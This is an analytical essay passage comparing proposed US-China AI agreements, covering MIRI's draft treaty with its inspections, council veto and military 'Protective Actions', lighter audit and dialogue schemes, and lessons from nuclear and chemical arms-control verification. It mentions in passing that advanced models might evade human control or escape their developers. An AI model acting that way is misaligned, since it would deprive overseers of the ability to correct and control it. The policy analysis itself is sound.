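Suppose American intelligence finds an industrial building in China that uses far more electricity than its declared business would explain. The building is not on the chip register, and analysts suspect it holds a cluster being used for a banned training run.

Under Article XI, the United States notifies China and sends its concern to the director-general and the council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. China might answer that the building is an aluminium works and send photographs.

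If the United States doesn't believe this, it can ask the council to help resolve it. The council supplies any relevant information it has, and can ask the agency to collect documents, hold closed technical meetings and recommend a solution. The United States can also request a challenge inspection under Article X. If the council agrees, China must open the building within 24 hours. Until the inspectors get in, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both countries must approve the members of the inspection team. The team may give the council only information relevant to compliance. A country doesn't have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

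The council then decides whether China has violated the agreement. The United States would not have to prove what China meant to do with the model, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build ASI. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring or new restrictions, make China give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

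Article XII defines these actions, which include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A state must have credible evidence and keep its response necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

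China could not escape the agreement's restrictions by withdrawing. Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. After that, it remains a lawful target if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build ASI.

The fixed deadlines in this procedure add up to six days, but the council has no deadline for ordering an inspection or reaching a finding. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors might arrive in time if the council acted quickly. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would finish in three days, before China had to explain itself.

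### A judge that either side can block

The council that makes these decisions is a political body. Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also encourages its members to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI gives no role to any court.

The council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to stand aside, so China could block the inspection, the finding and the remedy. In a dispute between the United States and China, the procedure therefore amounts to consultation with deadlines. In the website draft, eight of the 15 council members could order an inspection over China's objection. China might still refuse to admit the inspectors, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty.

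Under the November draft, a medium-sized declared run cannot begin until inspectors from both countries approve it, so disagreement stops the run. When a government suspects a secret run, however, disagreement lets the run continue. The draft is therefore stricter with developers who report their work than with a great power that conceals it.

However, a veto would not protect China from attack. Article XII lets a state take Protective Actions on credible evidence, without a prior finding by the council. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could judge the evidence for itself, impose sanctions and eventually bomb the site. The council would then review whether the attack was justified, and the United States could veto any finding against itself.

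In its latest form, the agency is strong mainly against countries outside the council, which would have no such protection. If the suspicious building were in Britain, the United States and China could order an inspection, find a violation and recommend an attack. Britain could join the debate if they invited it, but it could not vote or appeal.

Scher and colleagues answer that the United States and China would have disproportionate influence in any workable agreement. Each would also run its own verification effort, with full access to the agency's information, so neither would have to trust the other's judgment. This explains why the two governments might sign, but offers little to a third country that fears an unfair finding. The text allows for more council members, and a rule barring an accused member from voting would be an obvious fix, though neither great power would probably accept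 it.

### Using a procedure to hold back force

In Guzman's model, a ruling only makes a violation worse for the violator. The MIRI draft gives rulings a second purpose. Under Article I, the parties accept a dispute procedure in order to "minimize unnecessary Protective Actions". They can also use it to complain that another party has misused force. Scher and colleagues kept the deadlines short in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before attacking.

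This changes the arithmetic. Suppose compliance is 90 percent in Guzman's example, and that even when both states comply there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm leading to an attack that costs each of them 40. Without a dispute procedure, the agreement is worth 0.9 × (5 − 0.05 × 40) = 2.7 to each state. Now add a procedure that deters no violations at all but clears the innocent in time to prevent half of these attacks. If an adverse ruling still costs each violator 2, the value becomes

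0.9 × (5 − 0.025 × 40) − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4.

The numbers for false alarms are invented, but they show that a procedure can be worth having even if it deters no violations. But if compliance were only 50 percent, the same procedure would reduce the agreement's value from 1.5 to 1.0, because there would be more guilty states to punish and fewer innocent ones to protect. This supports Guzman's weakest prediction, that dispute clauses suit agreements in which violations are rare, better than his own example does.

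The threat of force may also make the veto less important than it looks. If China were innocent, it would have a strong reason to let inspectors into the aluminium works, because refusing would look like guilt and might provoke an attack. The inspection itself would then restrain the United States, whatever the council later decided. This would fail if the building held some other secret that China was determined to keep, or if the United States had already decided to attack.

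The draft needs force partly because MIRI thinks any superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, which makes the most natural response to cheating too dangerous. In the example agreement, the United States could respond to a secret Chinese training run by no longer declaring its own runs. On MIRI's view, a second run would only make things worse, so the remaining options are remedies such as sanctions, the surrender of chips and physical destruction.

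### Attacks on the wrong target

Any agreement that permits force can lead to an attack on an innocent state. Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the danger would act against it whatever the agreement's terms, and that clear conditions for using force would make misuse less likely. They insist that military action must be a last resort, but they also think potential violators must believe it could happen, because some leaders may mistakenly see ASI as a prize.

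States could still use force if the agreement didn't mention it, but the promise not to retaliate is much harder to believe. The cases that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for sabotage or bombing involved Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. For North Korea, which does, they cite only sanctions. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be between nuclear powers, and the victim seems unlikely to treat it as routine enforcement because of a clause it had signed years earlier.

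They cite as a precedent the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UN inspectors. But if Coe and Vaynman are right about his motives, he obstructed the inspectors because he feared being overthrown, and the attackers wrongly took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Governments could easily make the same mistake about a country that keeps inspectors out of a data centre.

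Monitoring under the draft would also make attacks easier. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips into a few known sites, partly because the sites would then be easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. The website draft gives the example of Iran, which agreed to keep its working uranium centrifuges at two sites, both of which Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this is the kind of advantage to an attacker that leads a state to refuse monitoring. Governments might accept the risk if they were sure they would never be accused of a violation, but few can be sure.

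Notes to the website draft mention gentler ways to stop a state that abandons the agreement. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also keep important clusters in third countries, which could seize them. A switch would be less dangerous than a missile, but each government would have to trust that the other could not use it by surprise or let a hacker find it. The draft includes none of these measures, on the grounds that it keeps to minimal methods of deterrence.

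### What states would have to give up

States may value AI too much to agree. Scher puts this objection as strongly as any critic, noting that the market for ozone-depleting chemicals was worth roughly $10 billion when governments banned them, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion on the stock market in August 2025. Comparing the size of a market with a company's stock market value exaggerates the gap, but the gap is certainly large. More powerful AI also tends to be more useful, so a ban would deprive states of the models they most want.

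Scher replies that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would destroy its owner too. Once leaders understood this, they would see less to gain from building one. Under the draft, people could also keep using existing AI, and the agency could permit larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

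MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement with wartime alliances between rivals. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. At its peak, US spending on the Second World War exceeded 40 percent of annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to AI development to cost much less.

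These cases show that rivals can make enormous sacrifices when they face a common enemy, but they give less reason to expect the cooperation to last. The longest of the seven alliances that MIRI lists, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, held for ten years, and MIRI itself calls it "brief and uneasy". A halt on ASI might have to last for decades while many people still doubted the danger. MIRI concedes that the threat is neither as clear nor as external as an invading army.

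The alliance would also need both governments to stay convinced of the danger from ASI. MIRI describes a plausible future in which one government is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to make it hesitate. The November design is weakest in that future, because the council's consensus rule would let the less worried government veto any inspection or finding. If both governments were fully convinced, the veto would do little harm, because neither would have much reason to cheat.

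MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In the path it sketches, the United States and China would start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after that.

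## Proposals that begin with lighter commitments

Several researchers think the United States and China could agree to little more for now than talks and notices, the first steps on MIRI's path. A modest agreement might also do more good than a strict one, because governments would be more willing to sign it and less tempted to break it. In Guzman's simple example, the diluted agreement is worth 92 and the ambitious one 85.

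An agreement can be light because it commits states to little, or because it does little to hold them to their commitments. The example agreement is light only in the first sense. It lets each country train models of any size but needs extensive monitoring. A joint statement on the dangers of AI is light in both senses and would need no inspections.

### Audits by national institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine each developer's models, protection against theft, and governance. A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Several countries,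 including Britain, the United States and Japan, already have such institutes.

One body would therefore monitor, judge and impose the consequence. The treaty is still lighter than the one Scher and colleagues propose at MIRI, because it allows large new training runs unless an audit turns out badly, rather than banning them outright. It also builds on institutes, most of which already exist.

The burden would depend on the threshold. The treaty proposals in the review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, one server with eight H100s would cross the lowest threshold in under four days. Under one proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers want it revised every couple of months.

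The power to pause would depend on a judgment about what a model can do, which is much harder to establish than a FLOP count. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that small changes to a test's prompts can change a model's score considerably and that the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher, Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions well and still be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon. A network that paused development after every worrying result would therefore sometimes stop a harmless model, and the government whose company had lost months of work would object strongly.

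The network would also be weakest in the two countries that matter most. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart body mainly represented the country in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. More than a year later, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) reported that China still had no central body for AI safety and divided oversight among several ministries and agencies. The American testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, about a sixth of the British institute's.

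Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the rules apply to companies that offer an AI service to the public, and none gives an outside evaluator an ongoing presence inside a laboratory. An auditor might never examine a large model that a Chinese company trained only for its own use.

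### Chips as the reward

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national law. Governments would first require developers to announce large training runs, then to assess the risks before training, and eventually perhaps to get permission. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor whether each country's rules met a common standard. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

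Certification would partly take the place of a ruling, and the penalty would be the loss of chip imports. The threat is strong because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. Each country's government could also halt a training run that broke the rules, punish those responsible, and stop the company from stockpiling chips.

For monitoring, Belfield proposes a chip register, random audits and, later, features built into the chips. Auditors could also receive anonymised reports of how data centres use their chips. They could check these reports by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test does not show the auditor what the chip is computing.

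*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what for, all of which the United States could introduce in about a year. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. The paper is about enforcing American export controls, but it suggests the same checks could help monitor an international agreement.

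The incentive works poorly on China. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and tightened the restrictions in November 2026, so a threat to withhold them would take away little that China still has. The United States would have to offer renewed access as a reward, and the value of that reward will fall as China makes better chips of its own. Belfield's plan seems to suit a group of friendly countries first. A related scheme, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together, leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of its five phases. Belfield also notes that the approach would make much less sense if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large concentrations of chips.

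### Inspections without an accuser

A treaty can also ask less of the state that suspects a violation. Under most challenge procedures, a government must accuse another before inspectors can visit. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that such challenges go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. Drawing on a database of past arms-control treaties, they propose a new inspectorate with three layers:

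- a global network that continuously collects power-grid data, chip export data, patterns of cloud use, and whatever measurements operators volunteer;
- on-site inspections, which could be routine visits to the most important sites or follow an anomaly or a state's request;
- a challenge right that an anomaly in the compute data sets off automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

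This proposal calls for a full inspectorate under a multilateral treaty, so it is hardly a light commitment overall. But the automatic trigger would remove one of the hardest political steps. If grid data showed that the Chinese aluminium works in the earlier example used more electricity than its declared business could explain, that alone would trigger an inspection. China could not block the visit through a council vote, although it could still refuse to let the inspectors in. It might also find the visit easier to accept because nobody had publicly accused it of cheating.

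The gain would be modest between the United States and China, since both governments readily accuse each other. It would be larger if the suspicious building were in a country that one of them protected.

The scheme depends heavily on how sensitive the trigger is. Suppose the network checks 500 data centres every week. If one check in a thousand raises a false alarm, inspectors would make 26 needless visits a year. A less sensitive trigger would miss more violations. Publishing the trigger rule could let a cheat stay just below it, but keeping it secret could lead states to suspect that the inspectorate was choosing its targets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work.

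They set aside whether the United States and China could agree to such a treaty. They also do not say who would decide whether an inspection had found a breach, or what would follow. That last omission is common in this literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, lists as one of its limitations that it covers how to detect a breach but not how to respond to one.

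### Restraint out of self-interest

An agreement would need much less enforcement if each government wanted to hold back on frontier AI anyway. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), holds that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy these systems in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

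Whether restraint is rational depends on what a government could gain by racing alone. Suppose, as in Guzman's example, that each state gets 5 if both hold back and 0 if both race. A state that holds back while its rival races gets −5, and the rival gets *T*. If *p* is a state's confidence that its rival will hold back, then holding back is the better choice when

5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > *Tp*.

If *T* is 4, the state needs to be more than 83 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Talks that raised its confidence from 75 to 90 percent would change its decision without a tribunal or a penalty. If *T* is 7, racing is the better choice even when the rival is certain to hold back. Restraint would make sense only if the state expected a penalty of more than 2 for racing.

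The numbers are invented, but they show where supporters of light and strong agreements differ. Light arrangements can work when the main problem is doubt about the other side, but they do little when it is temptation. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has repeatedly said the country that leads in AI "wins", a view that suggests a high value of *T*. The fear that an advanced model might escape its developer's control suggests a lower value, since a dangerous model is worth less to whoever builds it first.

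### What the two governments could do now

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) thinks that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach at present. Under the alternative, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would meet to compare what they had learned.

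Sheehan suggests that at these meetings American researchers, who have more experience of frontier safety, could explain how they test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Chinese officials could explain the system of compulsory registration and testing they have run for four years. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models, so each side would have to choose what to share. As a rule of thumb, Sheehan considers a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable probably worth giving even to an adversary.

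No one would monitor compliance under Sheehan's proposal because it would impose no obligations. It has no procedure for disputes or breaches. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that the approach may prove insufficient. He also insists that China should not be able to trade safety promises for looser chip controls, because half-hearted safety work done as a concession would not succeed. That rules out the main incentive in Belfield's plan. The two proposals could still be compatible if chips were a reward for passing inspections rather than making promises, but Sheehan wants no bargaining in the dialogue at all.

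Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for a little more. Written before the September talks, it suggested five results for them:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing AI development;
- a regular working group on how each country uses tests and restrictions;
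- a declaration that both sides should publish research on aligning and controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The definition borrows its wording from a Chinese state television post that called for distinguishing real threats from mere technological competition. A narrow definition would be useful later, since any agreement needs to define what it covers. But the proposal does not specify who would check each side's compliance, who would settle disputes, or what would happen after a breach.

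Monitoring and enforcement hardly matter for one of the five commitments, publishing safety research. The Center for American Progress points out that the United States might benefit from publishing its research even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could use it to make their own models safer, and anyone can download many of those models. A commitment that benefits a country even when the other side doesn't keep it needs no monitoring or enforcement. Few commitments have this property, and a commitment to hold back on training is not one of them.

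The governments set up a dialogue and an incident channel that month but made no agreement about slowing AI development, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures and treats judging them as arms control as a mistake. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

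Other proposals would give the talks more structure. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* describes a coordinating group with specialised subgroups, introduced in phases. The plan includes consultation and review after an incident. This is the mildest form of dispute resolution, but it is more than most of these plans offer. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, also sees little hope of a binding treaty for now. In *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026, he proposed that countries create an international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on the bodies that set standards for global finance.

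In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper from the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and 10 colleagues prepare for commitments that governments have not yet made. They want to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this data centre carried out no run above 10²⁶ FLOP in March" rather than "we train our models responsibly".

They discuss three approaches that can complement one another, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, the first would include audits and inspections, the second cryptographic checks, and the third monitoring of chips or data centres. The approaches would fail in different ways. An auditor can be biased, a cryptographic proof covers only the data supplied to it, and a power meter cannot show what a computation was for.

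The paper aims for dialogue and joint research, so it proposes no limits for either government. It also notes that the methods vary in maturity. Proof has attracted some interest on the Chinese side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that modern cryptography can show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

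The proposals from *Just Security* and the Safe AI Forum are mainly about whether and how to verify restraint. Five of the other proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What states promise | Who monitors | Who settles disputes | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Oversight of training above a compute threshold | Auditors, under a network of national institutes | The network judges whether risks are acceptable | The network can pause development |
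| Belfield | National rules that meet a common standard | International AI Agency | In effect, the agency, through certification | Loss of advanced chip imports |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Whatever a future AI treaty requires | New inspectorate, with automatic triggers | Silent | Silent |
| Sheehan | Nothing binding, only exchanges on testing and regulation | Nobody, though officials learn from the talks | Silent | Silent |
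| Center for American Progress | Emergency line, shared definition, working group, open safety research, joint statement | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### False assurance

The most serious danger of a weak agreement is that people will trust it. Suppose China tells the United States that it has no large undeclared training run. It would say the same if it were hiding one, so the statement alone should not reassure American officials. If they relax anyway, they are worse off than without the agreement.

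Sheehan answers that nobody should take the other side's word, and that conversation reveals whether officials have thought hard about a risk and built safeguards against it. This is probably right about competence, but it doesn't test honesty, since a government with a secret training run might send very well-informed people to the talks.

Audits can also mislead. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want verified, and documents "fragile assurance" in seven cases, including ones in the EU, the United States and the Council of Europe. This is a bigger problem for Scholefield and colleagues' treaty than for the example agreement, which depends only on knowing how large a training run was. Under reporting rules in the EU, the United States and China, developers describe their own systems, and the UN Scientific Advisory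 Board says that such self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

An incident channel has the same problem at an earlier stage. Lee and Hedlin note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The US government can't pass on warnings it never received, and the Chinese government could easily take the silence to mean that nothing had gone wrong.

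The other worry is that a weak agreement will replace a strong one, because leaders can announce it, take credit and move on. The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* cites the rules for behaviour in cyberspace as a warning. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. Its successor broke down in 2017 over self-defence and the law of war. In 2021 two parallel UN groups reaffirmed those 11 norms, which are still not binding.

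That history shows that soft norms do not harden by themselves, and that such a process would be far too slow for AI. It doesn't show that the norms displaced anything better, because the major powers disagreed about the law itself and might well have ended up with no rules at all. We would need some sign that a strong AI agreement was available before concluding that a weak one was crowding it out, and in late 2026 there was little. Trump wrote during the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". David Sacks, one of his AI advisers, told Fox News that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its commitments.

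Supporters of a modest start reply that the two sides need a way to build trust. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after they had built that trust. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but that the two presidents could create political space just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

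One spying scandal could undo the political trust built over years of meetings, but technical trust may last longer. If American and Chinese engineers had each spent a year trying to fool the same power sensor, both governments would know how far to rely on it, even if relations had since collapsed. IFP, an American think tank, therefore wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures as well as joint guidelines. This is the better half of the reply because it addresses David Sacks's objection directly. If a government thinks it can't verify an agreement, it has a reason to find out what verification would require.

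There is little direct evidence yet that habits of cooperation form in this field. Cooperation has been difficult even between two American companies, which could have reached an agreement without diplomacy. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's models, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a report by The Information.

A light commitment is more likely to lead to a stronger one if it produces evidence that a later monitor could use. Suppose two governments agreed to notify each other of large training runs, without inspections, and attached hashes of the operators' records to every notice. If they agreed to inspections three years later, inspectors could request the old records and use the hashes to detect any that an operator had since altered. A government that expected this might be more careful about what it declared from the start.

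## How monitoring compute differs from monitoring weapons and nuclear material

Most proposals for an AI agreement, strict or light, borrow from older treaties. Belfield modelled an agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and MIRI adapted its dispute deadlines from the Chemical Weapons Convention. People who think monitoring can work often point out that rival states have let inspectors into missile factories and uranium plants for decades.

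Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, are more doubtful. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They also argue that some problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. The first point is a stronger objection to MIRI's proposed ban than to the example agreement, which requires only declarations. The second applies to both, because declarations provide little assurance if nobody can check them.

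### Four older kinds of monitoring

How far the older experience carries over depends on what monitors had to count and what they could find.

| | What monitors count | Physical trace | Telling lawful from unlawful | Who owns the sites | Can anyone undo a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear material** (IAEA) | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Radiation, and particles that can last for years | Degree of enrichment, and whether any material is missing | Governments and power companies | Usually, by removing or diluting the material |
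| **Chemicals** (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Residues that a laboratory can identify | Type, quantity and purpose | Mostly private companies | Yes, by destroying the stock |
| **Missiles** (1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles) | Missiles and launchers | The missiles themselves | Size and type | Governments and their contractors | Yes, by destroying the missiles |
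| **Nuclear tests** (test-ban treaty) | Explosions | Shock waves and radioactive gas | Shape of the signal, and presence of the gas | Matters little, since most sensors are elsewhere | No |
| **Training runs** (example agreement) | FLOP | Heat and power use, which do not show the purpose | Operators' records, checked against the chips | Mostly private companies | Only by finding every copy of the model |

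The IAEA has the most developed system for counting. According to NEI Magazine, its inspectors first look for missing items. They may then weigh some items and measure their neutron or gamma-ray emissions, which shows the amount of nuclear material to within 1 to 10 percent. To find the smallest discrepancies, they send samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis, which narrows the uncertainty to between 0.1 and 1 percent.

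Even careful measurement can miss the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as an amount from which a state might make one. At a plant that processed 8,000 kilograms a year, an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent would be 8 to 80 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and seal containers and equipment, and the IAEA reports that they verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. Compute accounting has the same weakness, because measurement error can hide a training run spread over many data centres. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with this kind of imprecision, so it is a poor reason to think that AI monitoring must fail.

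Nuclear material and AI chips differ much more in the evidence they leave behind. Enriched uranium stays enriched, and particles of it can remain on a plant's walls for years. An AI chip used for a month in a banned training run looks the same as one used for a month to answer users' questions. Inspectors may find no evidence of the run unless somebody recorded what the chip was doing at the time.

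A gap in monitoring is more serious for compute than for nuclear material. Georgia Tech describes nuclear inspection as depending on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken chain of verification. North Korea broke the chain in 2009 by expelling IAEA inspectors. Since then, other countries have relied on satellite images, seismic data and airborne traces of gases such as xenon. If China expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP there in 29 days. Satellites might show that the building was hot, but the chips would release nothing like xenon that could show what they had computed.

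The network that detects nuclear tests is a poor model for monitoring AI training. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 337 facilities in the network, whose instruments pick up shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. The suspected state doesn't have to cooperate because this evidence crosses its borders, whereas monitors of AI training would have to get their best evidence from inside the data centre.

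Of the four older systems, the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the closest precedent for the example agreement's declaration rule. The two have nearly the same design, in which companies may carry on a lawful activity but their government must declare it above a certain quantity. For example, armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and companies now make it in large quantities for plastics. Under the convention, a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, and larger producers are open to routine inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to monitor because AI chips have many civilian uses and the nerve agent sarin has none, but sarin is a more extreme case than phosgene.

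The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a good precedent for controlling chips but not models. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Missiles and racks of chips both have to leave through a gate in a large vehicle. But a training run produces a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that an employee could carry in a pocket.

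A government that broke a missile treaty could destroy the extra missiles in front of inspectors, but one that trained a banned model could delete it in front of them and still have a copy. Its engineers would also keep what they learned from the training run, as they would after a nuclear test. But a hidden model falls behind as developers train better ones, whereas hidden plutonium stays usable for decades. A violation that monitors missed might therefore matter much less after two years, unless the violator had used the model to gain something lasting, such as faster AI research.

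### Whose inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who carries out inspections under arms-control treaties, using 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The data come from an Uppsala University database that covers 128 agreements, according to AMC Insights. Inspectors could work for the parties themselves, a new organisation that the treaty created, or an existing organisation.

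Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Two states can inspect each other, but a hundred states would struggle to organise thousands of mutual inspections. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

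Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as a strong precedent for institutional inspectors, which makes sense for the multilateral AI treaty they have in mind. For the example agreement, the same figures are evidence against institutional inspectors, because a joint secretariat would be unusual in a treaty between two states. The United States and China would normally send their own inspectors to each other's data centres. Each government would trust its own inspectors more than a secretariat's, but would also have more reason to fear that the other's were spies.

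The figures show who inspects, which is only part of what makes an inspection effective, because a treaty could use neutral inspectors and still give them very little access. In a separate analysis of 31 agreements, AMC Insights also considers the number of inspection mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, and whether visits happen automatically or only on request.

Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras that transmit data continuously, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as support for putting continuous monitoring first in their plan. That order seems right because a training run leaves little evidence. But the comparison adds only modest support, because their examples, the IAEA and the test-ban organisation, would need remote sensors whoever employed the inspectors.

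Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked at clauses protecting national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other ways of collecting intelligence. These clauses forbid each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. All ten in the data are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. They say that a multilateral AI treaty that didn't obstruct national technical means would be novel, but it would have at least two precedents. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, and the nuclear test-ban treaty both have such clauses.

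In the example agreement, such a clause would let each government photograph the other's data centres from space and could forbid disguising them, for instance by hiding their power supply. It would help less than the older clauses did with missiles, because analysts would also need intercepted messages, hacked files or a source inside the laboratory. The older clauses protected only methods consistent with international law, so they would be an awkward basis for protecting hackers.

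### Borrowing from the IAEA's toolbox

A country could reject an "IAEA for AI" and still copy some of the agency's methods. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the agency uses to assess a country's nuclear programme. They draw on three streams of information: what states report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news and trade data. Analysts compare the streams, so a government that makes a false declaration must also keep the other evidence consistent with it.

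For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent that could monitor AI models and compute. The ratings reflect technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and time required. The results vary widely, as three examples show.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents and chip shipments, tagged by country and company | High |
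| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about compute use, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | Confidential lists of the chips, servers and network equipment in each data centre | Low |

The IAEA's database takes little staff time to run. Its software collects new material twice a day, tags it by country and facility, and uses AI to rank its relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their assigned countries. Independent researchers could build a similar database about AI without permission from any government or company.

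Krawec rates tools by how easily they could be introduced now, not by how much they would help. The hardware inventory scores low because no international body has the power to demand one. The example agreement would create a body that could receive an inventory, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a chip register in under a year. The database could start sooner, but a government hiding a training run would try to keep the run out of the news. The database would mainly help reveal contradictions, such as a power contract far larger than a declared data centre should need.

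The IAEA's staffing would be harder to copy. The agency has more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under safeguards, and about 275 inspectors regularly visit sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the organisation enforcing the chemical treaty already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

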